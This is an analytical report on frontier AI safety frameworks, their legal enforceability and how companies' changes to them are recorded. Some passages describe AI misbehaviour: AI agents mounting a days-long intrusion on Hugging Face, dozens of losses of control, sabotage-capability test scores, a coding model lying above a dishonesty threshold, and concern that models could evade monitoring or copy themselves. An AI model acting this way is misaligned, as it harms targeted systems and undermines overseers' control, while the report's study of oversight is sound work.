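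OpenAI has made its position less clear. The Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on deployment, and says the two documents together explain its practices. California could argue that OpenAI made at least that appendix part of its legal framework by doing so. OpenAI could answer that referring readers to more information doesn't make that information a promise. The suit the state filed against the company in November relies on other laws, so it probably won't settle the question.

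California's ban on false or misleading statements also applies to voluntary policies. If Anthropic published a policy and secretly ignored it, the state could sue over the deception, but it might have no false statement to sue over if Anthropic openly changed the policy before departing from it.

Version 3.0 was a change of that kind. When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December, it wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it dropped its unconditional pledge. Anthropic did this openly and explained it at length, but the pledge had been kept in the voluntary policy, which had little legal protection.

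Gallagher objects that Anthropic treats binding law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments" and warns that other companies will follow. Gallagher thinks audits alone would not solve this, because Anthropic would probably pass an audit based on its compliance framework. Gallagher wants an outside body to write the standards, as an independent board does for American company accounts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also criticizes the industry's frameworks as having "weak teeth", though it calls Anthropic's comparatively detailed.

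Anthropic says it keeps the documents separate because they have different purposes. It wants the voluntary policy to focus on the gravest dangers, such as threats to human existence, rather than include every legal obligation. California's law also covers much smaller disasters. A single document serving both purposes would be longer and harder to follow. A company might also set fewer ambitious goals if it could be fined for missing them.

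These are good reasons to have two documents, but they do not explain why the binding one should contain fewer firm promises. Anthropic expects to keep its present weapons protections whatever its competitors do, and it could promise this in the compliance framework without committing to an ambitious goal it might miss. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recounts that Karnofsky had hoped governments with enough political will would treat voluntary practice as a "floor" for regulation. If Gallagher's reading is right, Anthropic's legal commitments are weaker than its voluntary practice.

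### What system cards and risk reports add

A framework explains how a company will judge its models, while a system card gives the results for a particular model. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners. Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards removed. In the system card for both, Anthropic reported tests under its voluntary policy and its compliance framework. It judged the risk from misalignment to be low, but acknowledged that making Fable 5 generally available created new ways for it to cause harm. Readers could not have learned from either framework which safeguards each model would get.

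Risk reports contain more of the company's reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. The voluntary policy then had a threshold for models able to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the company concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Someone who read only the policy would not learn how hard the company found it to apply the threshold.

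Since version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic has promised a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks and describe any notable departures from the safeguards in the previous report. Anthropic must also disclose when it has missed a goal on its roadmap. If a report relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models make Anthropic's own contribution to the danger relatively small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it.

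The reports also cover some unreleased models, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. California receives only confidential summaries of risks from internal use, so the risk reports may be the public's best source on these models. But Anthropic writes the reports and decides which internal models are risky enough to include.

### An outside review and a stock market filing

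Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. A redaction is significant if it prevents readers of the public version from meaningfully judging whether they agree with the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly unredacted copy and comment publicly on the reasoning and the redactions. They may not reveal confidential information, but Anthropic may not otherwise restrict what they publish. Anthropic must also arrange a review, public or private, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

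Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

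The framework explains how Anthropic defines faster progress but not how fast its progress was. The August report gave the company's account of its speed, which METR found reason to doubt. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so the public cannot use that evidence to check METR's estimate.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research would help competitors, including less careful ones. The details would also be commercially valuable to Anthropic, and readers cannot tell how much each consideration mattered. METR's conclusions are still more credible than an unsupported statement from the company, because METR saw the withheld evidence and published a finding unwelcome to Anthropic. METR also disclosed that the redactions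 covered most of its strongest evidence, so readers know roughly how much they are missing.

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the document in which a company preparing to sell shares to the public describes its business and risks to potential shareholders. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this finding on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

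This is consistent with METR's estimate, but METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole. The company can also meet the threshold by expecting a doubling that it has not yet seen. METR's figure does not by itself show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic did not confirm in the filing that current models had already doubled the pace.

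In the filing, Anthropic disclosed that it believed it had reached one of its own thresholds, which is information no framework could contain. Under the policy, that judgement goes in a risk report, and the next one after August was due between November and February. Securities law gave Anthropic a strong reason to tell investors sooner, since shareholders can sue a company that misstates or leaves out important facts when it sells shares. California's maximum penalty of $1 million is tiny beside an offering of about $81 billion.

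Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold does not automatically stop development or release. Its immediate effect on disclosure is also uncertain. Anthropic is automatically required to commission an outside review when a *model* crosses the threshold, but it based its finding on future models and the overall pace of progress, so it could argue that no present model has triggered the duty. Under the earlier pledge, Anthropic could not have continued until a model able to dramatically accelerate AI progress had the required safeguards.

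## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex: an outside reader tests a release against the framework

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs computer code. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping a safeguard that its own Preparedness Framework required for such a model. The group relied mainly on documents that OpenAI had published. OpenAI denied the accusation. The case could become the first test of the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

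### A model treated as "High"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports three kinds of test: hacking puzzles, finding and exploiting flaws in real web applications, and attacking simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first OpenAI model to pass the thresholds on all three. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

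OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule the rating out, and announced that it was "activating the associated safeguards". It did not conclude that the model definitely was High. The simulated networks in its tests had no active defenders and fewer distractions than real ones, so OpenAI regards passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for that rating.

Most of the card's account of those safeguards concerns misuse by outsiders, but the dispute is about protection against misalignment when OpenAI's own staff use the model. A model that is skilled at hacking and has aims of its own might evade the company's monitoring, sabotage its research or copy itself elsewhere. OpenAI monitored internal use asynchronously, so it could not rely on the monitoring to stop a harmful action in progress. The company acknowledged that this fell short of what a Safeguards Report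 on internal use would need. OpenAI uses these reports to set out its evidence that a model's protections are good enough.

### Two readings of one clause

In a note to the same passage, OpenAI wrote that it had recently realised the framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. The Midas Project argued that the High rating alone required the safeguards.

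Four passages in the framework bear on the question.

| Passage | What it contains | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | Misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | Midas Project |
| Risks of High cybersecurity, in the next column | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that can bypass controls could undermine OpenAI's handling of every other risk | OpenAI |
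| Potential response to long-range autonomy | A misalignment safeguards report if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Midas Project, on balance |
| Arguments that misalignment safeguards are sufficient | The model cannot carry out tasks autonomously | Midas Project |

OpenAI's best argument is that the safeguard exists to prevent the danger in the next column, which requires both abilities. But tables of risks and precautions don't usually work that way. A laboratory's safety sheet might warn that a gas cylinder can explode in conjunction with a fire, and require staff to store it in a steel cabinet. Nobody would conclude that the cylinder can stay on the bench until a fire starts. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can test a model for autonomy in advance, while a laboratory can't know when a fire will start. That difference would help OpenAI more if it had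 a good test for autonomy.

The third passage creates another difficulty for OpenAI. If a model with long-range autonomy already needs a misalignment report once it is rated High in any category, a cybersecurity rule with the same condition adds little. OpenAI could answer that the framework calls the report only a "potential" response, and that the cybersecurity rule makes it a requirement.

The fourth passage seems the most telling because it already provided a place for the argument OpenAI made in February. If OpenAI believes its model lacks autonomy, it can make that case in the Safeguards Report, where its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, can examine the evidence. Under the framework, lack of autonomy is a way to satisfy the requirement, which suggests that OpenAI did not mean it as a reason to skip the requirement.

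The stricter reading also predates the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Gallagher reports that, after the release, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the language was not ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought OpenAI was calling the rule ambiguous to avoid admitting that it had not followed or updated its plan.

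The Midas Project has the better reading, although the "probably" suggests that even a careful reader with no stake in the February dispute could have some doubt. The clause also covers only *large-scale* internal use, and whether OpenAI's use met that condition remains open. OpenAI based its public defence on autonomy rather than scale. It described monitoring across its internal use of Codex, but did not state how many employees used this model or for what.

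### Whether the model was autonomous

If OpenAI's reading is right, the outcome depends on long-range autonomy, which the company could not measure well. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust evaluation or threshold for this capability and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown the capability on these proxies and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding.

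Some of the outside testing supports OpenAI. Irregular, a security company, gave the model multi-stage attack scenarios that required planning and recovery from errors, and the model solved none of them. It also failed the network scenarios that required the most evasion of defences.

Other results in the same card suggest the opposite. OpenAI wrote that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult security problems after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

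Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found little covert misbehaviour but a marked rise in the model's ability to sabotage AI research when told to. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's sabotage tests, against 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo cautioned that such gains might weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI had made this kind of argument about autonomy. But Apollo's tasks were short, so the results are not direct evidence of long-range autonomy.

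None of this proves that the model was capable of long-range autonomy. But OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, while treating it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that capability. If OpenAI had treated autonomy the way it treated cybersecurity, either reading of the clause would have required the safeguards.

### The two possible violations

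California could bring a case under SB 53 on two grounds, the first being that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework. OpenAI did not announce its separate legal framework until May, so in February the document it had to follow was most likely the Preparedness Framework. The state would need to show that the model was trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model, that OpenAI staff were using it on a large scale, and that the Midas Project read the clause correctly.

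California would not need to show bad faith, since the law's good-faith exception applies only to statements. If OpenAI sincerely misread its own rule, it still broke the rule. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and California could ask a judge to treat a framework the same way, though OpenAI would object that a framework is not a contract.

The second ground, a misleading statement about compliance, looks weaker than the first. The state could point to OpenAI's announcement that it was activating the associated safeguards, or to its later assurance that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The good-faith exception helps OpenAI somewhat here, because the company disclosed the weakness in its monitoring and its interpretation of the clause in the same document as the announcement, which suggests it was not trying to hide a breach. But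 the statement must also have been reasonable, and that again depends on how the clause is read.

OpenAI could have avoided most of this by rewriting the clause before the release, because the law lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" for this reason.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public case has followed over GPT-5.3-Codex. A week after that statement, Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters about a new AI oversight unit. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* also reports that the state told OpenAI it had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products, after Bonta's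 office helped oversee the company's restructuring. The investigation Bonta discussed in the interview, however, concerned sexual images made with xAI's chatbot.

### The question returns in July

OpenAI promised in the system card to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework, but it had apparently not done so by late July. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, still listed misalignment safeguards for heavy internal use among the consequences of a High rating.

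By then the July attack on Hugging Face had revived the dispute. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and a more capable unreleased model. About 700 agents took part in an intrusion that lasted roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Johnston argued that a model able to do this clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Both models were later and stronger than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack does not settle what that model could do. But it does make OpenAI's narrower reading much less useful to the company from July onwards. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

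The attack also raised the question of whether the unreleased model had reached Critical, the higher threshold. A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given a general goal. The framework then requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

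Calvin and Johnston both thought the model appeared to qualify. Johnston conceded that the phrase about severity could be disputed, since nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents could have exploited the most serious class of flaws. The second way to qualify depends on whether Hugging Face counts as a well-defended target and whether the agents' methods were new. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after its review.

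OpenAI gave a partial answer on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack, and that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not name the unreleased model involved in the attack.

OpenAI tightened security around Astra and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet the new requirements, but planned to continue developing the model under stricter controls. This satisfied the framework if listing those controls counts as specifying a Critical standard. OpenAI could say that it does, but an outsider could not check because the company described the types of control without publishing the standard they had to meet.

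One new measure addressed the weakness from February. OpenAI extended monitoring for misalignment to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and testing, with a security response that could interrupt dangerous activity.

The state would have found the halt rule harder to enforce than the February clause, because by then OpenAI's framework under California's law was the Frontier Governance Framework, which has no such explicit rule. Nolan's articles in Fortune reflect the change, with the February article reporting the watchdog's view that OpenAI's commitments were now legally binding and the July article describing the Preparedness Framework as voluntary.

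### Google and xAI

Gallagher relays similar complaints that The Midas Project made about two other companies. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before it answers. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

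When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any evaluations of the updated Deep Think, a spokesperson replied that it ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had also carried out further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch. The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a short report on the model. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that people had been using a frontier model for seven days without a published evaluation.

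The inference is plausible but unproven. Part of the gap in scores could come from extra reasoning time, since Deep Think was compared with a model in its ordinary mode. A high score on abstract puzzles is also not evidence of a dangerous capability. But Google's promise depended on a gain in performance, and this gain was large. If Google ran further evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise to test, and the remaining complaint is that nobody outside the company could read the results.

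xAI had a much more precise rule. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it appears to believe when it has a reason to. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that it had designed the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a computer than in one that only chats.

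xAI's answer is hard to accept unless the framework contained an exception for coding models, and Gallagher describes the threshold as clear. California could not have penalised the release under SB 53, which took effect four months later. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, one point inside the limit. That may reflect real improvement or training aimed at the test, and the score alone cannot distinguish them.

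The exact number made the case easier for outsiders, who could see that 71.9% exceeds 50%. OpenAI's critics had to compare four passages and then dispute a capability that no one could measure. xAI could still argue that its rule covered a different kind of model, so a numerical threshold needs an equally clear statement of which models it covers.

### California turns to older laws

California's investigation of OpenAI became public in September, after the Hugging Face attack. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) described a formal inquiry into the incident alongside wider monitoring of whether AI companies were obeying the state's laws. The state served the subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

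The suit's unfair competition claim does not depend on which document is OpenAI's official framework. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so a misleading promise in a voluntary policy, a blog post or a system card could support a claim. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made deceptive promises about safety and security, including that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also points out that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed 27. OpenAI responds that it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

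The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If the judge counted every customer who relied on a misleading promise, the total would be far larger. Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change the practices and give up any profits from them, which could matter more than the penalties.

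Other states are using similar laws. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, alleging among other things that they had falsely assured users ChatGPT was safe. That case concerns harm to users, including self-harm, rather than the risks that frameworks cover, but it applies the same principle to a safety claim. Iowa's attorney general leads 15 states that are seeking information about the Hugging Face attack. In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote that the company had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated.

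### The federal route

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* calls the inquiry the first official US enforcement action on rogue AI agents. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

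Federal law has no equivalent of SB 53 for the FTC to enforce, but it has long banned unfair or deceptive business practices. The agency considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect their choices. It has used this rule for years against companies that broke promises in their own privacy policies, even though no law had required them to make those promises.

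A risk framework could work the same way. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tells the public that it won't deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. If the FTC found that OpenAI had released such a model without those safeguards, it could argue that the promise was deceptive. It could do so whether or not the model used 10^26 operations, and whichever document OpenAI had named as its framework under California law. It could make the same argument about Anthropic's voluntary policy. The FTC would not have to prove that a company meant to deceive, so a sincere mistake about an ambiguous clause would be a weaker defence than it is against a misleading-statement claim under SB 53.

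The FTC would still have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A business that connects GPT-5.3-Codex to its own systems might care whether the model is likely to sabotage its work, but it is less clear that the business chose the model because of how OpenAI monitors its own staff's use of it. Vague wording would be another obstacle, since a promise of "appropriate" safeguards is hard to prove false. As under SB 53, a company that openly changes its policy, as Anthropic did in February, might leave no false statement to pursue.

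For a first violation, the FTC usually obtains an order governing the company's future conduct, and it can seek heavy penalties if the company breaks that order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order about its privacy promises. An order against an AI company could make a voluntary safeguard binding. It could also require outside assessments of whether the company followed the safeguard, which SB 53 does not require.

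The same reasoning also applies to pledges made outside a framework. On 29 September the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a statement of principles at the White House committing them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The agreement is not binding, but the FTC could treat a public pledge as a claim about how a company operates. The FTC would then have to prove that the company's controls were not robust, which is much harder than comparing 71.9% with 50%.

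## How publications and changes are recorded

A company can replace the framework on its website, and readers can't see the old wording unless someone saved it. This also makes deadlines hard to check, because an outsider has to know when the company made a change and when it disclosed it. California gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change, and the European code gives a signatory five business days to show the AI Office a new version. None of the laws requires a regulator to publish a dated record of frameworks and their changes.

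### Four dates for one change

A company decides on a change to its framework, puts it into effect and publishes it, and an outsider notices. These four events can be weeks apart. For example, if Larkspur weakened its rule on cyberattacks in 2027, outsiders might not notice until weeks after the change took effect.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 May | Larkspur's board approves the new rule |
| 17 May | The rule takes effect |
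| 10 June | Larkspur posts the new framework |
| 28 June | A researcher notices the change |

California's 30 days start when a company makes a material modification, but the act does not specify whether that means approving a change or putting it into effect. Larkspur was eight days late if approval counts, which makes the deadline 2 June, but six days early if the effective date counts, which makes it 16 June. The European code is clearer. Its five days start when the company confirms the new version, so the AI Office should have had access by 10 May.

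The researcher could easily mistake 28 June for the publication date and accuse Larkspur of missing even the later deadline by 12 days. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that monitors online policies, made a similar mistake when it gave 12 July 2026 as both the "date detected" and the "effective date" of a change to OpenAI's page about its Frontier Governance Framework. It had found only that a copy saved on 12 July differed from one saved on 10 July.

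Companies can leave their dates unclear too. Anthropic's policy page gave only one date, "last updated" 26 May 2026. Version 3.3 took effect that day, but the company may have posted it on a different day. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish each new version on or before its effective date, so version 3.3 should have been posted by then. The policy also requires the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the changelog does not give the date of the board's decision.

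### Who keeps records

Besides the companies' own changelogs, readers can use METR's index of frameworks, the Midas Project's Watchtower, ConductAtlas, and general web archives such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also runs a portal where companies report how they manage AI risks. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes this portal.

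| Record | Who keeps it | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changelog | The company | The company's account of what changed and why | Anything the company leaves out |
| Framework index | METR | Each version, with its month | The exact day, and what changed |
| Watchtower | The Midas Project | Changed or broken commitments, with an analysis | Changes the group does not notice or pursue |
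| Automated comparison | ConductAtlas | Regular copies of a page and the differences between them | Whether a difference matters, and changes in linked files |
| Web archive | The Internet Archive and others | Copies of pages, each with a time | The exact time of a change, and the reason for it |
| Reporting portal | OECD | Companies' answers to standard questions | Frameworks and their revisions |

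### The promises missing from OpenAI's changelog

A changelog is usually the quickest way to learn what a company has changed, but the company decides what goes into it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) promised tests, with no safeguards in place, on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". For example, OpenAI might have trained a model further on laboratory methods before testing how much it could help someone make a pathogen. The aim was to find the worst that a determined attacker could get out of the model.

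OpenAI dropped this promise in version 2, published on 15 April 2025. It still committed to using the best available tools to test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, but it mentioned fine-tuning only as an example of what those tests might include "if the weights will be released". OpenAI keeps the weights of most of its models private, so the example does not apply to most of its releases.

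An appendix to version 2 lists 12 "key changes", and none of them mentions the dropped promise. The closest is the sixth, where OpenAI said it was providing "more detail on our capability elicitation approach", and a reader would take that as an addition. OpenAI's same-day announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risks.

Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler noticed almost immediately. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that he had accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" but said he was happy overall to see the framework updated. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz told readers not to rely on the list as a changelog because it was incomplete.

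Comparing the two versions confirms the omission, and Adler's example was not the only one. In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms, more than doubled. It also promised independent audits of its test results, though it left their frequency to its Safety Advisory Group and leadership. Version 2 ties testing mainly to new deployments and calls for outside evaluation only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it. The list of 12 key changes includes neither revision.

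OpenAI disclosed some unwelcome changes, including the removal of persuasion from the framework's risk categories and its decision to "deprioritize" safety drills. It called the list "key changes", which implies that there were others. No entry is false, but anyone who relied on the list would have thought OpenAI's testing promises had only grown. Readers can check this because the 2023 version is still on OpenAI's server.

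Anthropic is more candid about weakened rules in its changelog. In the entry for version 2.0, the company acknowledges that it extended one interval between full assessments from three months to six, and explains that the shorter interval forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. But the entry for version 3.0, its most important revision, is one of the shortest. That version dropped the pledge to pause, yet the entry only describes "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to a blog post. In the policy, Anthropic commits to keeping past versions of its safety roadmap online, but for the policy itself it promises only to keep the current version on its website.

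### Alerts about a loading message

Software can compare pages without depending on a company's summary. According to ConductAtlas, every record it keeps includes the page's address, the time of capture and a hash, a string of characters computed from the document. If anyone later altered the saved copy, its hash would no longer match the recorded one. But the hash cannot show whether a change to the page matters, because it changes as completely when a company deletes a stray word as when it raises a danger threshold.

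ConductAtlas's alerts about OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework illustrate the problem. The alert of 12 July 2026 was about a missing title and the word "Loading…", which had appeared on the page. On 5 September, ConductAtlas (2026) reported that "Loading…" had gone and that a message saying the browser could not play video had appeared among the links to related articles. ConductAtlas's *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) shows at least four more alerts about the page, which has about eight sentences, between 20 and 30 September.

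The service labelled the July and early September changes as having no substance. On 8 October it withdrew the 5 September alert because improved software had found the same text in both copies. ConductAtlas' *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) explains the error and gives the dates of the alert and its withdrawal. Someone who had cited the alert could therefore find out what went wrong, which would have been harder if the service had deleted it.

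Missed changes are a more serious problem than false alarms about formatting. ConductAtlas was monitoring the short web page on which OpenAI announced the framework, but the framework itself is a separate PDF of at least 20 pages. If OpenAI rewrote a threshold in the PDF and left the announcement alone, this comparison would not detect it, and a compliance officer who relied on the alerts could miss a weakened safeguard.

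Monitoring the PDF would fix that, but OpenAI's 2025 framework is a complete rewrite of the 2023 one, so software comparing them would mark almost every sentence as changed. The missing promise about fine-tuned models would be one of hundreds of differences. Listing the promises in the old version and looking for each one in the new version is more useful. This takes a person who understands the subject, though the 2023 framework is only 27 pages long.

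### Using web archives to date a change

ConductAtlas directs readers to the Wayback Machine so they can check its records independently. An archived copy proves that a text was online when the copy was made, and two copies can narrow down when it changed. If the archive had saved Larkspur's old framework on 2 June and the new one on 20 June, the company must have published the change between those dates. That would show that it missed a 2 June deadline, but not whether it met one on 16 June.

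Archives save pages at irregular intervals, and a saved page does not always include the PDF it links to. Readers can reduce both problems by asking the Wayback Machine to save a specific page or file. Someone who expects a company to revise its framework could save the PDF every week, which would date any change to within a week.

### What METR and the Midas Project add

Archives can only save documents that companies have published, so recording a missing framework requires knowing which companies promised one. An earlier version of METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed 11 companies with frameworks and seven others, including Mistral, Nvidia and Zhipu, that had made the Seoul commitments but had not yet published a framework.

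METR also marked xAI's framework as a draft. Gallagher writes that the draft, published in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and that xAI published a more complete version in August, six months after its own deadline. A record with only the first publication date would have made the company appear to be on time.

METR dates versions of Anthropic's policy only by month. It lists versions 3.1 and 3.2 under April 2026, although they took effect 27 days apart. Monthly dates are precise enough for a history of the policy, but not for checking a 30-day deadline.

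The Midas Project's Watchtower is closer to a collection of case files. The group compares what companies do with what they promised, and sometimes asks them for an explanation. It obtained two statements from Google about how Google tested Deep Think, which an automated comparison of Google's pages would not have produced. But the group campaigns for stricter rules, so it has more reason to look for weakened commitments than for improvements. OpenAI also disputes the group's reading of the GPT-5.3-Codex case. Watchtower is a good place to find possible violations, as long as readers check the company's documents.

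### The OECD's reporting portal

The OECD's portal grew out of the Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of large democracies began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to answer a standard set of questions about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The first round produced 25 reports. In May 2026, the OECD launched a simpler version, meant partly for smaller businesses, and more than 50 organisations pledged to use it (OECD, 2026).

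Standard questions make it easier to compare companies, and the portal keeps their earlier reports beside the new ones. However, the portal covers AI practices in general, and its participants include the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have filed reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral are not on the list, although Mistral had pledged to file under the new version.

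The portal's publication dates probably show when the OECD posted a batch of reports, not when each organisation submitted its own. The OECD gives 2 October 2026 as the publication date of 31 reports, but assigns 16 of them to the second quarter, which had ended three months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic both have reports dated 15 April 2025 and 2 October 2026, more than 17 months apart. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* required a report at least every 12 months, but the final version only invites organisations to update theirs annually.

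The OECD does not review or verify what organisations submit. Under the pilot rules it could remove an organisation from its public list for acting inconsistently with its report, but it would presumably have to learn of the inconsistency from someone else.

### A worked record

A more useful record would have one entry for each disclosure event. Each entry would list the developer, document, version and model concerned, with the four dates given separately. It would include a summary of the change, what triggered it and the company's justification, along with any redactions and a link to a saved copy of the text.

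The table applies this to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. "Not found" means that neither the companies' documents nor the trackers described above contain the information.

| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Version | 2.2 | Not found; "v1" is ConductAtlas's label |
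| Decided | Not found | Not found |
| Took effect | 14 May 2025 | Not found |
| Published | May 2025; exact day not found | 28 May 2026 |
| Noticed | By 23 May 2025, when an outside researcher criticised the change | By 10 July 2026, when ConductAtlas had a copy of the announcement |
| Trigger | Not found | New legal requirements, including those in California and the EU |
| Summary | Security rules no longer require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders | New document applying parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal duties |
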